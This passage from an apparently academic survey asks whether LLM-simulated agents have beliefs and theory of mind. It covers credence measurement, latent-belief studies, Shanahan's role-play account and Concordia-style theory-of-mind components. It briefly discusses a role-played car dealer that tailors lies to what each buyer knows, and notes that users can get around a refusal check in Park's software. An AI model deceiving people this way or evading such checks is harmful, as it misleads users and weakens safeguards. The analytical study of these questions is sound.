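Keeling and Street first claim that researchers who attribute confidence to LLMs mean it literally. Many of these researchers say they want to train models to be honest about their own confidence, which would make no sense if "confidence" were only shorthand for a useful statistic. Keeling and Street also claim that LLMs plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. For example, researchers can train a second network to predict better than chance, from an LLM's internal activity, whether the sentence the LLM is processing is true. This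 shows that the LLM has information about truth, but not that it has a degree of confidence in each sentence.

The third claim is that even if LLMs have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. The simplest method is to ask the LLM how confident it is. However, an LLM picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so it may answer 75 per cent now and 90 per cent a minute later. Another method is to ask the same question a hundred times and count how often each answer appears. The count depends on settings that the user controls, such as the temperature, which makes the words' probabilities more or less even. Researchers could avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training and letting the LLM pick from every possible word, but Keeling and Street see no positive reason yet to think that the spread of answers reflects the LLM's confidence.

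Researchers can also look directly at the probabilities that the LLM assigns to possible next words. Suppose they ask an agent whether Sam is running for mayor, and the LLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, "sure" 0.05, "no" 0.25, "probably" 0.12 and "triangle" 0.03 (the numbers are invented). If confidence is just the probability of "yes", it is 0.55. Since "sure" means the same thing, it seems right to include it, which gives 0.60. "Triangle" is not an answer at all, so one might count only the words that affirm or deny:

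confidence = 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71

This calculation also discards "probably", which is a good way to express confidence. It is unclear how to combine a 12 per cent chance of saying "probably" with a 55 per cent chance of saying "yes". Rewording the question can also change all of these probabilities.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number, inferred from some of an LLM's answers, could predict the others. They did this rather than treat any single answer as the belief because a degree of belief, if an LLM has one, should affect everything the LLM says and decides on the subject, though with some noise.

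One study tested nine LLMs, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 16 prompts about 500 cases in each of three domains. The LLMs had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and eliminate someone every night. By day, the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to remove a suspect. Smolin and Wilder used transcripts of games between leading LLMs. In one case, the LLM receives everything that one player, Alex, has seen. Alex is the doctor, Kai died during the night, and only one player has spoken so far. The prompts are about another player, Jamie. Three of them ask how likely Jamie is to be a werewolf. One of these asks for a number, one for a choice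 of five ranges, and one for a rating on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

The other thirteen prompts ask for decisions. One asks whether the LLM would vote to eliminate Jamie if this were the final vote. The remaining twelve present four trade-offs in three ways each. For one trade-off, a prompt tells the LLM to vote against Jamie if the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is at least 20 per cent. Another offers a bet that wins four points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses one point otherwise. A third penalises missing a werewolf four times as heavily as voting out an innocent player. Someone who cared only about the average result would treat these as the same decision, because at a probability of 20 per cent the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

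Smolin and Wilder call the inferred number *z*. It runs from 0 to 1, and is a latent variable, meaning that they cannot observe it and have to estimate it from the answers. For a decision between yes and no, their model is:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

The left-hand side is the logit of the probability that the LLM answers yes to prompt *j*, given *z*. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which converts the range from 0 to 1 into a scale with no upper or lower limit. Alpha is higher for prompts to which the LLM more readily says yes. Beta, which must be positive, determines how sharply the LLM's answer depends on *z*. The LLM is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals −αⱼ ÷ βⱼ.

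Suppose that, for the prompt with the 20 per cent threshold, alpha is 2.77 and beta is 2. The LLM switches from no to yes at a *z* of 0.2, as the prompt instructs. It votes against Jamie 94 per cent of the time if its *z* for Jamie is 0.5, but only 16 per cent of the time if its *z* is 0.1.

The model treats the LLM's numerical estimate as a noisy reading of *z*, drawn from a distribution with mean *z*, which ties *z* to the scale of probabilities. It also requires beta to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and successful prediction would be little evidence of belief.

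After estimating the alphas and betas on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on cases they had held back. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable LLMs scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker LLMs scored much lower. Giving *z* a second dimension made no detectable difference.

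The model also predicted the strongest LLMs' decisions in a domain and presentation format that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. Weaker LLMs were more sensitive to presentation, often needing a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Their answers still varied systematically with *z*, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these LLMs also have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

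These results partly address the worry about asking an LLM how confident it is. For the best models, the single numerical estimate had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other evidence combined, so it is a good guide to what else the LLM will say and choose. Keeling and Street could reply that this does not show that the estimate matches an internal state. Smolin and Wilder do not claim that it does, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that LLMs have beliefs.

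Interpretationists have the most reason to be impressed when an agent passes this test, but even they need it to meet a further condition. A simple calculator that worked out a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would pass perfectly. Dennett's condition rules out the calculator, because a description of its design explains its output at least as well as talk of beliefs would. Nobody has a comparably simple alternative to talk of beliefs for explaining the output of a large LLM.

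The LLMs in the experiment also lacked most features of a simulated agent. They had no persona or memory stream, and they answered isolated questions about a game instead of playing it. They had to judge Jamie's role, so the belief in question is first-order. An LLM could score highly without representing what Jamie thinks about Alex.

### Whose beliefs they are

In Smallville, one LLM produced the words of all 25 inhabitants. If there are beliefs in the town, they might belong to the LLM, to a temporary run of it, or to inhabitants such as Isabella.

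In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms leave open whether the agents have beliefs and desires in the full sense. He considers several possibilities for what such an agent might be. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) calls this part of the inquiry interesting but ultimately a dead end, though the answer determines how many believers a simulated town contains.

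| Possible believer | What it is | What this would mean in Smallville |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, wherever it runs | One believer for the whole town |
| Hardware | The machines that run the network | Believers that have no stable connection with any inhabitant |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs on one continuous text | A new believer with almost every request |
| Thread | A series of instances that take over the same record | Perhaps one believer per inhabitant |
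| Character | The simulated person | One believer per inhabitant |

Chalmers rejects the model because it does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rejects the hardware because providers may send successive parts of a conversation to different servers, and each server handles many conversations at once. He settles on the thread, which can continue even if a different model takes over halfway.

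Beckmann and Butlin think that replacing the model also replaces the mind. As an LLM processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them to process later words. These results can include something like an intention. When researchers asked the LLM Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word of the line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. A different model could not use these stored results, so it would have to process the text again and might finish the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

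Their argument fits a long chat better than a simulated town. Smallville's program assembles a new prompt for each plan, reaction and line of dialogue, so Isabella's intention to hold the party lasts from breakfast to lunch only as text. If believers are instances, Isabella is many brief believers over the day, all drawing on the same memory stream. If believers are threads, she could be a single believer, provided that the memory stream counts as the record that links the instances.

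Smolin and Wilder tested how much instances of a model differ. They had two LLMs reason in writing about each case five times, and asked for five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Yet estimates that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict estimates that followed another. Characters in a simulated town would probably also differ where their memories differ, and otherwise share many assumptions because they share an LLM. If so, a consensus among them is weak evidence that a group of people would agree.

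Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether the believer could be a stable profile of traits and values within the LLM, such as that of the helpful assistant. Researchers can detect some of these profiles in the network's internal activity and switch them on or off. The LLM probably has no such profile for Isabella. An LLM can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin profile, and Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that its internal representations of what is true stay largely the same when it plays a historical figure.

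Keeling and Street (2026) give the most direct defence of the view that the character has beliefs, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Roberta wants everyone to enjoy the game and has ideas about how the queen would behave. Attributing these attitudes to Roberta predicts the game at least as well as attributing desires to the queen. It also explains the moments when the players break character, so there is no need to count the queen as a further mind. Keeling and Street argue that an LLM has no counterpart to Roberta, because it has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it produces. Attributing beliefs to the character is then the best way to predict the conversation, and for an interpretationist that is enough for the character to have beliefs.

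Keeling and Street contrast LLM characters with Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends on a desert island in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck and a second castaway each guessed what Wilson was thinking, Wilson would never do anything to show which of them was right, whereas an LLM character's replies can correct them both. However, Keeling and Street are discussing characters that emerge between a human user and an LLM, each of which models the other. In Smallville, LLM output is on both sides of the conversation, and a further argument would be needed to show that two characters can sustain each other in this way.

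Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition that a character has no beliefs of its own if someone else's thoughts about its behavior explain that behavior. Without this condition, their account seems to imply that the characters in a carefully planned novel have beliefs, since the novelist works out what each would do given what they believe and want. They compare such characters to a marionette, which has no beliefs, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. By the same standard, Isabella has no beliefs of her own if the LLM decides what she does by thinking about what she would do. Evidence that the LLM has beliefs about its characters can therefore weaken the case that the characters have beliefs, and vice versa.

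The choice also affects any test of theory of mind. If the characters have beliefs, Isabella can be right or wrong about what Maria thinks. But if only the model has beliefs, it may just be predicting what it would write in Maria's place when Isabella predicts Maria correctly. Premack and Woodruff had a similar concern that Sarah was only choosing what she would have done herself, so they changed the actor. The equivalent here would be to run Maria on a different LLM and see whether Isabella still predicts her correctly.

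## The case that simulated agents only portray characters with beliefs

A sceptic can accept everything Smolin and Wilder found about LLMs' answers and still hold that Isabella only portrays a woman who believes there will be a party. An actor playing a widow speaks and moves like a widow, and the audience can anticipate her next line by thinking about grief, but nobody concludes that the actor's own husband has died. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has developed a view of this kind in several papers since 2022, and his argument starts from what an LLM does when it completes a sentence.

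### Likely words and true sentences

Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", an LLM will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that we are really asking the LLM which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in text people have published, rather than who walked on the Moon. Similarly, "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" leads to "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star". It matters to readers that the first answer is a fact about the world, the second a fact about a novel, and the third hardly a fact at all, but the LLM's task is the same each time.

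Shanahan then imagines Alice asking which country is south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and BOT, a question-answering program built on an LLM, gives the same answer. Bob understands that the question came from Alice and that his answer will affect what she believes. After years of friendship, he has a good idea of what she already knows. If she doubts him, he can look it up and change his mind. BOT can do none of this. Its LLM has learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, which Shanahan considers a different kind of thing from knowing where Burundi is. Someone can learn that "little" follows "twinkle twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" states no fact. He concludes that BOT does not "properly speaking" have beliefs.

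Shanahan rejects the objection that an LLM must develop something like knowledge to predict text so well. He argues that its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth, because the LLM by itself has no access to anything its sentences could be true of. Research that Keeling and Street discuss has since undercut this claim by showing that the network's internal states differ between true and false sentences. His more basic requirement is harder to dismiss. A believer must be able to revise its beliefs in response to evidence from the world, and an LLM that only continues text cannot check anything against the world.

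### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains why it is often useful to describe a chatbot as wanting or believing things. An LLM has learned from novels, screenplays and interviews how different kinds of people talk. When a prompt describes one of them, the LLM generates what such a person would plausibly say. We can then say what the character wants or believes, as we would for a character in a play, without claiming that the LLM wants or believes anything.

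The comparison with an actor is misleading in one respect, because an actor usually settles on a character in advance and a language model doesn't. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object, and at the end it names one that fits them all. If the user regenerates that final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, the text so far is consistent with a range of possible characters, and each new line narrows that range.

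A stored memory removes some of this looseness. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could write down its object in hidden notes, and Isabella's memory stream does the same for her plans. If someone reran the morning before the party, the party would probably be in her plan every time. But if Maria asks whether Isabella has ever been in love and the stream contains nothing about it, the LLM will make up an answer, and it may make up a different one in a rerun. The case that Isabella has a belief is much weaker here than it is for the party.

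There is also no actor behind the character. Shanahan and colleagues write that it is "role-play all the way down": the LLM has no true voice or hidden agenda of its own. They conclude that the character's beliefs are part of the fiction. Keeling and Street start from almost the same premise, that an LLM has no counterpart to the player Roberta, but conclude that the beliefs must belong to the character. The two sides disagree about whether a portrayal with nobody behind it can amount to having beliefs. Watching Isabella more closely will not settle this, because both sides would predict the same lines from her.

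Their account concerns LLMs before developers train them to be helpful, and they say it is unclear how much of it still holds after that training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend a similar idea to finished chatbots. In their view, this training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the LLM can simulate. They compare talking to the Assistant with talking to a character in a story, but they recommend reasoning about its psychology in human terms.

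### Regret as a line in a story

Some of the agents in the rumour experiment expressed what Diamond and Banerjee called "internalized regret". On the role-play account, this regret is a line that the LLM wrote for a character. The LLM's training text includes many accounts of people who spread a rumour and wished they hadn't, so the LLM is likely to produce a statement of regret when a program like Park and colleagues' prompts it for a reflection. Once stored, the line affects what the agent says next.

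A novelist works in much the same way. If she writes in chapter three that a character is sorry, she remembers it when writing chapter four. The regret explains why the character apologises, even though nobody actually feels it.

Behaviour alone can't show whether an LLM holds a belief or only portrays it, so Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined the LLM's internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on 800 true and 800 false statements. Then they had the LLM Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

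A prompt was enough to make the LLM answer every question about its identity in character, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Training it on 300 answers in the character's voice also had little effect on this representation. Falsehoods that the character believed rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When a user challenged one of these falsehoods with "Are you sure?", the LLM defended it 14 per cent of the time. A more intensive method, which trains the character's worldview into the network, raised the score by 0.12 and the rate of defence to 62 per cent.

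This is good evidence for the sceptic, since the inhabitants of most simulated towns get their characters from a prompt. It is not conclusive, partly because the role affected the probe's ratings: falsehoods that the character believed were rated less false than those the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may be detecting something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. And Isabella's case differs from Darwin's. The LLM learned in training that there is no aether, which conflicts with Darwin's view, but even if Isabella's belief in a party at Hobbs Cafe is only a pretence, the LLM has learned nothing that contradicts it.

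Training can also produce attitudes that outlast a role. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), the trained beliefs affected unrelated tasks and persisted when the LLMs took on other roles. LLMs trained to believe that they were incapable were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know" than those trained to believe the opposite. The sceptic's argument would therefore be weaker against a town in which each inhabitant had its own specially trained LLM than against Smallville.

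### When the need for caution lessens

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan asks when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word originally applies to the behaviour of creatures that find things out and act differently as a result. If someone asks whether the pot over there is full of water, a person can walk over, look inside and report back, but an ordinary chatbot can't. Shanahan rejects some readers' interpretation that he meant an LLM can never have beliefs because it is just a word predictor.

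Shanahan argues that the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as systems do more. He considers an LLM on its own completely passive and finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs. A chatbot at least behaves in some way. The word fits better for systems that also process images, retrieve web pages or run code, and better still for those that control a robot or an avatar in a game-like world. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he cites Park's agents and the Concordia framework among developments that are "gradually closing the gap between role play and authenticity". If an assistant makes a plan and sends a real email, he sees little difference between playing someone who intends to send it and intending to send it. He is more doubtful that such an assistant has desires, because it has no needs of its own.

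Isabella is well above BOT in this series. When she is near the refrigerator, the program reports what is in it, and this can change what she says later. However, the world she checks her words against is limited. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), which puts the "actions" and "goals" of Park's agents in quotation marks, objects that the effects of every possible action in a simulated environment are determined beforehand. Smallville was somewhat less fixed, because the LLM decided how objects changed when agents used them. But the same LLM then produced both Isabella's expectations and some of the facts that were supposed to test them.

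### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no program could understand anything merely by running. He imagined a man who speaks only English, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer running a program also only follows rules for symbols, so Searle concluded that running one isn't enough for understanding. He also pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

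Suppose someone passes the story of Sally and Anne, written in Chinese, to the man in Searle's Chinese room. He sends back the symbol for "basket" without knowing that the question was about a girl, a marble or a belief.

Functionalists define mental states by what they do, whatever they are made of. Many of them reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person can understand it although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can respond that the man's head would now contain a second system, whose understanding he does not share. Whether a simulation produces the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulation of rain isn't wet, but a program that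 simulates adding two numbers really produces their sum. Searle's rainstorm comparison works only if understanding is more like rain than like addition, which is the point in dispute.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the usual replies to Searle dispute who or what understands without saying what understanding is. It also points out that Searle's Chinese room would have to answer arithmetic questions about any numbers. There are infinitely many of these, so no finite rulebook could list the answers, and the book would need methods for working them out. Similarly, a rulebook that could handle any story about who saw what would need a method for tracking what each character had seen, even if the man using it never realised that the symbols described people.

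One can therefore accept that an LLM uses information about minds in useful ways without concluding that it has a mind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), for example, credits LLMs with functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have unified beliefs or intentions. It proposes reserving words such as "belief" for carefully specified functional roles.

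### Whether behaviour could settle it

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave GPT-3 and 1,156 crowdworkers stories like Sally and Anne's, along with versions in which the main character sees the object being moved. GPT-3 favoured the correct location for 74.5 per cent of the passages. The crowdworkers scored 82.7 per cent, after the researchers excluded nearly half of them, mostly for wrongly answering questions about where the object really was. Current LLMs do much better than GPT-3 on stories like these, so the study is now useful mainly for its analysis of what a pass would mean.

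Trott and colleagues call one response the duck test, after the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. Under this test, the same evidence counts for machines as for people. Psychologists have used false-belief tasks to argue that infants and apes can represent beliefs, and anyone who accepts that argument would have to accept it for an LLM that did equally well. They would also have to doubt that this ability requires an inborn mechanism or a social life, since the LLM would have learned it from text.

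A supporter of the duck test also has to say how much testing is enough, because the marble program from the first section would pass a test with only one story. Trott and colleagues favour a strategy that the philosopher Marta Halina proposed for animals, which is to test the same ability in several different situations. An ape may only have learned that a rival with closed eyes doesn't react. If it responds in the same way to closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, it more plausibly understands that the rival can't see. A simulated agent could be tested with a neighbour who was asleep, one who was in another room and one who had been told a lie.

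The opposite response is axiomatic rejection, which denies from the outset that LLMs can reason about minds, because they have no body, no connection between words and things, or no life among other people. On this view, if an LLM passes a test, the test must be at fault. But psychologists use the same tests on infants and apes, so this casts doubt on those findings too. No success could change the mind of someone who holds this view, so they cannot consistently use an LLM's failures as evidence for it. Shanahan's scepticism is different, because he says which further capabilities would make him less cautious.

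Trott and colleagues also describe an intermediate position, which they associate with the psychologist Tomer Ullman. On this view, a test can be valid for people but not for LLMs, because we judge minds partly by the process that produces the behaviour. Anyone who holds this view needs evidence about the process and has to decide how similar it must be to ours. The philosopher Ned Block observed that a standard based only on behaviour may be too liberal, so that almost anything counts as having a mind, while one that requires a close match to human psychology may be chauvinistic. Trott and colleagues do not endorse any of the three positions. The intermediate one has a practical advantage for simulated agents, because researchers can inspect both the prompts and the network's internal activity.

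### Misplaced trust

There may be practical reasons not to credit agents with beliefs, whether or not they have them. In their paper on the ethics of generative agents, Diamond and Banerjee argue that memory and reflection make these agents seem more human than earlier virtual assistants without making them fundamentally more intelligent. Users may become attached to the agents or trust them too much, even though the agents still invent facts, fail to recall information they have and repeat biases from their training text.

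Researchers can make a similar mistake with their results. The agents' apologies in the rumour experiment may have come from the LLM's training in politeness, in which case they don't show what a town's residents would do. A town council that read about the experiment and took the agents' regret at face value might conclude that people who spread rumours tend to correct them, and that it doesn't need to step in.

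Safeguards against this kind of misreading are weak. Park's software asks the LLM to rate how strongly a user's question treats an agent as human, and refuses to answer if the rating is too high. Diamond and Banerjee point out that nobody has tested whether the LLM can judge this reliably, and that users can ignore or get around the check.

These are reasons for caution whether or not the agents have beliefs, because a creature with beliefs could still be unreliable or behave quite unlike a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends treating what chatbots say as pretend play, without ruling out that artificial minds are possible. But *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that anyone who uses LLMs as stand-ins for people has to assume that the models share some human qualities. Simulation researchers can at least say which qualities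 they are assuming and check those against data from people.

### What an author has to keep track of

A sceptic about belief can accept that agents model one another. Shanahan and colleagues' own example of deception requires this kind of modelling. They imagine an LLM that plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has got both to reveal this. To play the part well, the LLM should mislead A only about the age and B only about the mileage.

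On the role-play account, the dealer doesn't literally intend to deceive anyone. But to tell the right lies, the system must keep track of what A and B each know and use the difference. That is a synthetic theory of mind, even if the dealer is fictional. Someone committed to axiomatic rejection could refuse to call this belief attribution and still agree that the system predicts which lies would work.

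It does not follow that LLMs do this. An author can write convincing dialogue without keeping track of who knows what, but a detective may then mention a clue she never saw. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that one person could expose the dealer by playing buyer A in one conversation and buyer B in another. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a simulated agent adjusts what it says based on what each listener knows.

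An LLM simulating an agent has a harder task than a novelist in one way. A novelist decides what all her characters know and can reread earlier chapters to check. The LLM that writes Isabella's next line normally receives only Isabella's memories, so it has to infer what Maria knows from what Maria has said and done in front of Isabella.

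## Ways to build a model of other minds into an agent

Smallville's software doesn't prompt the LLM to work out what Maria knows before writing Isabella's next line. The LLM may do so anyway, but a researcher who wants agents to model one another can make it an explicit step. On this engineering view, a theory of mind is a component of the agent, like its memory or its planner. The designer specifies the component's inputs and outputs and how the agent uses the outputs, then tests whether they are accurate and whether they change the agent's behavior. People who disagree about whether Isabella has beliefs can build the same component and accept the same tests.

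*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* gives a reason to prefer separate components that a researcher can inspect. When a simulated resident turns against a new policy, the researcher can't easily tell from the LLM's output how much the policy influenced her, let alone why. If one component records what she believes her neighbours think, the researcher can at least check whether that record changed before her own view did.

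The methods range from adding one question to a prompt to retraining the LLM. To compare them, suppose an agent called Nora has organised a party in the village hall and sees Ben leave just before it starts.

### Concordia and the reflection prompt

The simplest method is to ask the LLM, before Nora acts, what Ben is thinking, and then include its answer in the prompt that produces her action. Researchers can do this in Concordia, the framework in which Lombardi and Lenci tested GPT-4. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*.

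Concordia borrows its structure from games such as Dungeons and Dragons, in which a game master narrates the world and the other players act in it. A Concordia agent states what it is trying to do, for example "Alex makes breakfast". The game master, which also runs on an LLM, determines what happens, records the event and sends each agent a description of what it would have noticed. It also tracks quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money or votes, and can reject an action that breaks the rules, such as spending money the agent does not have. Willowbrook had no such record, so Maya and Pedro could disagree about whether they had eaten breakfast.

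The game master also controls who knows what. If it judges that an agent missed an event, it sends that agent nothing. An appendix to the Concordia paper describes a part of the game master that tracks everyone's location but tells each agent only its own. In such a simulation, Nora would not automatically know where Ben had gone.

Each agent has a long-term memory like Smallville's memory stream and a set of components, each of which maintains a short text about one aspect of the agent or its circumstances. Many components consist of a question for the LLM. The original design draws on a proposal by James March and Johan Olsen that people act as though they were asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Other components are ordinary code. A hunger component, for example, can count the calories an agent has eaten.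 In simplified notation, the program alternates between two steps:

zⁱ ~ p(· | fⁱ(z, m))

a ~ p(· | fᵃ(z))

In the first step, component *i* produces a new text, zⁱ, from the agent's memory, *m*, and the components' current texts, *z*. In the second, the agent produces an action, *a*, from the components' texts. Each *f* arranges its inputs into a prompt, and *p* is the LLM's probability distribution over replies, from which the program draws one. The second step does not use *m*, so what Nora remembers about Ben can affect her action only through the components' texts.

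Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used this design in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. Their basic agent had one component that summarised its observations and another that assessed the situation. They then added a theory-of-mind component, which prompts the LLM to judge what the partner is like and how they will probably react, based on their past behaviour. In one game, an agent decides how much money to entrust to a partner who may keep it all. If the partner once paid to punish a selfish player, the component might output "She cares about fairness and will probably return a fair share". The program adds this text to the decision prompt. Cross and colleagues found that the component changed whom the agents trusted.

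A researcher can add or remove such a component without changing the rest of the agent. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Concordia in which the game master is also made of components. In each agent, exactly one component chooses the action, and the others supply context. If an agent keeps failing in negotiations, a researcher can replace its planning component or add one for social reasoning, and see whether that solves the problem.

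Removing the component removes an instruction, but the LLM keeps whatever it learned about people in training. The component that assesses Nora's situation might well still output "Ben is leaving, perhaps because nobody told him about the party". An ablation therefore measures what the explicit question adds, and an agent that does equally well without that question may still be reasoning about minds.

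The LLM's answer to the question can also be wrong. Simulations offer an unusual way to check it, because the researcher decides what each character wants. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used Concordia to run 1,200 simulations in which one character has a hidden motive. For instance, a colleague who seems helpful is either supporting the user or secretly undermining them. A simulated user then describes the events to an AI assistant, which has to identify the motive.

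In a sample of 300 simulations, a majority of ten human raters identified the motive 97 per cent of the time when given the events themselves, and 88 per cent of the time when given only the user's first message. None of the twelve LLMs scored above 81 per cent from the first message alone, though some scored almost perfectly when they could read the events. The assistants in this study were outside the simulation, but agents in a town often have to rely on someone else's account too. A component that works well when Nora watches Ben may work less well when she only hears about him from Maria.

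### Keeping a record and revising it

A reflection prompt usually produces a single description of the other person. *ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead stores up to three sets of beliefs, desires and intentions that the partner might have, each with a percentage for how confident the agent is in it. In its prompts, a belief is what the partner takes to be true, a desire is what the partner would like to bring about, and an intention is a desire that the partner has to some extent committed to pursuing.

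The percentage measures how sure the inferring agent is about another agent's state of mind, not how sure the other agent is of anything. Nora might be 30 per cent confident that Ben has not heard about the party, and 50 per cent confident that he knows and is looking forward to it. Many earlier systems recorded only whether a character's belief was true or false, so they could not represent Nora being unsure what Ben believes.

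Nora cannot compare her record with Ben's real thoughts, so the program compares its predictions of his replies with what he says. Suppose she calls out, "See you later?" The program takes the set with the highest confidence and has the LLM use it to predict Ben's reply. If that set says he is looking forward to the party, the LLM might predict "Wouldn't miss it!" Ben actually replies, "Later? I'm off home to watch the football." A second model scores how similar the two replies are, from 0 to 1.

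The program then shows the LLM both replies and prompts it to consider whether the partner's real beliefs, desires and intentions might be ones it had not thought of. Yang and colleagues call this counterfactual reflection. The LLM writes a plan for changing the record. It can add a possibility, change a confidence, or delete a possibility whose confidence has fallen to zero, but the confidences must still add up to 100%. Here, it would probably raise its confidence that Ben has not heard about the party. Nora's next line is based on whichever set now has the highest confidence.

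Yang and colleagues tested this in conversations between two agents. The first sought empathy or was deciding whether to donate money, and the second tried to comfort or persuade it. Only the second agent kept a record of its partner. A conversation counted as a success if, within ten turns, the first agent judged that its partner had understood its beliefs, desires and intentions. With GPT-4, the full method raised the success rate from 43 to 55 per cent in the empathetic conversations and from 45 to 55 per cent in the persuasive ones. A version that revised the record without comparing predictions and replies succeeded in 51 per cent of the empathetic conversations and 41 per cent of the persuasive ones.

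These results are encouraging but weak. Yang and colleagues drew the characters from 100 sample dialogues, and with so few conversations, a gap of 10 or 12 points could be due to chance. When human annotators compared the inferred beliefs, desires and intentions with the real ones, precision (the share of positive identifications that are correct) was only 0.33 to 0.55 with GPT-4 and the full method. The first agent's judgements that it had been understood were no more reliable, with a precision of 0.26 to 0.56, so it may have been wrong in some of the conversations counted as successes.

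Comparing predicted replies with actual ones is also an imperfect test of a partner model. Ben might say something unexpected because he is distracted, even if Nora is right about what he wants. Or he might say "See you!", which she could have predicted from good manners alone.

Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar record in *Resonant Minds*, a system for animated characters that talk on video. At each turn, an LLM describes the partner's belief, desire, intention and emotion in ordinary language, based on the partner's words, voice and facial expression. It then drafts several replies. Three further prompts score each draft from 0 to 10 for empathy, progress towards the speaker's private goal and consistency with the speaker's personality, and the program uses the draft with the highest average. The conversations scored higher on some measures of dialogue quality than those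 written by a single LLM that could see both characters' private goals. This does not show that the LLM inferred the partner's mental state correctly, because a character can sound thoughtful while misjudging its partner.

### Working backwards from actions

When Ben mentions the football, ToM-agent leaves it to the LLM to decide how far to raise or lower each percentage. Bayes' rule determines the size of the change. It says how probable a hypothesis *h* is after an observed action *a*:

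P(h | a) = P(a | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(a | h′) × P(h′)

P(h), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(a | h), the likelihood, is the probability that the person would act this way if the hypothesis were true. The denominator sums over all the hypotheses so that the resulting probabilities, called posteriors, add up to 1.

Nora is considering three explanations for Ben's departure. The priors and likelihoods are invented:

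| Hypothesis about Ben | Prior | Chance that he leaves | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has not heard about the party | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| He knows and does not want to come | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
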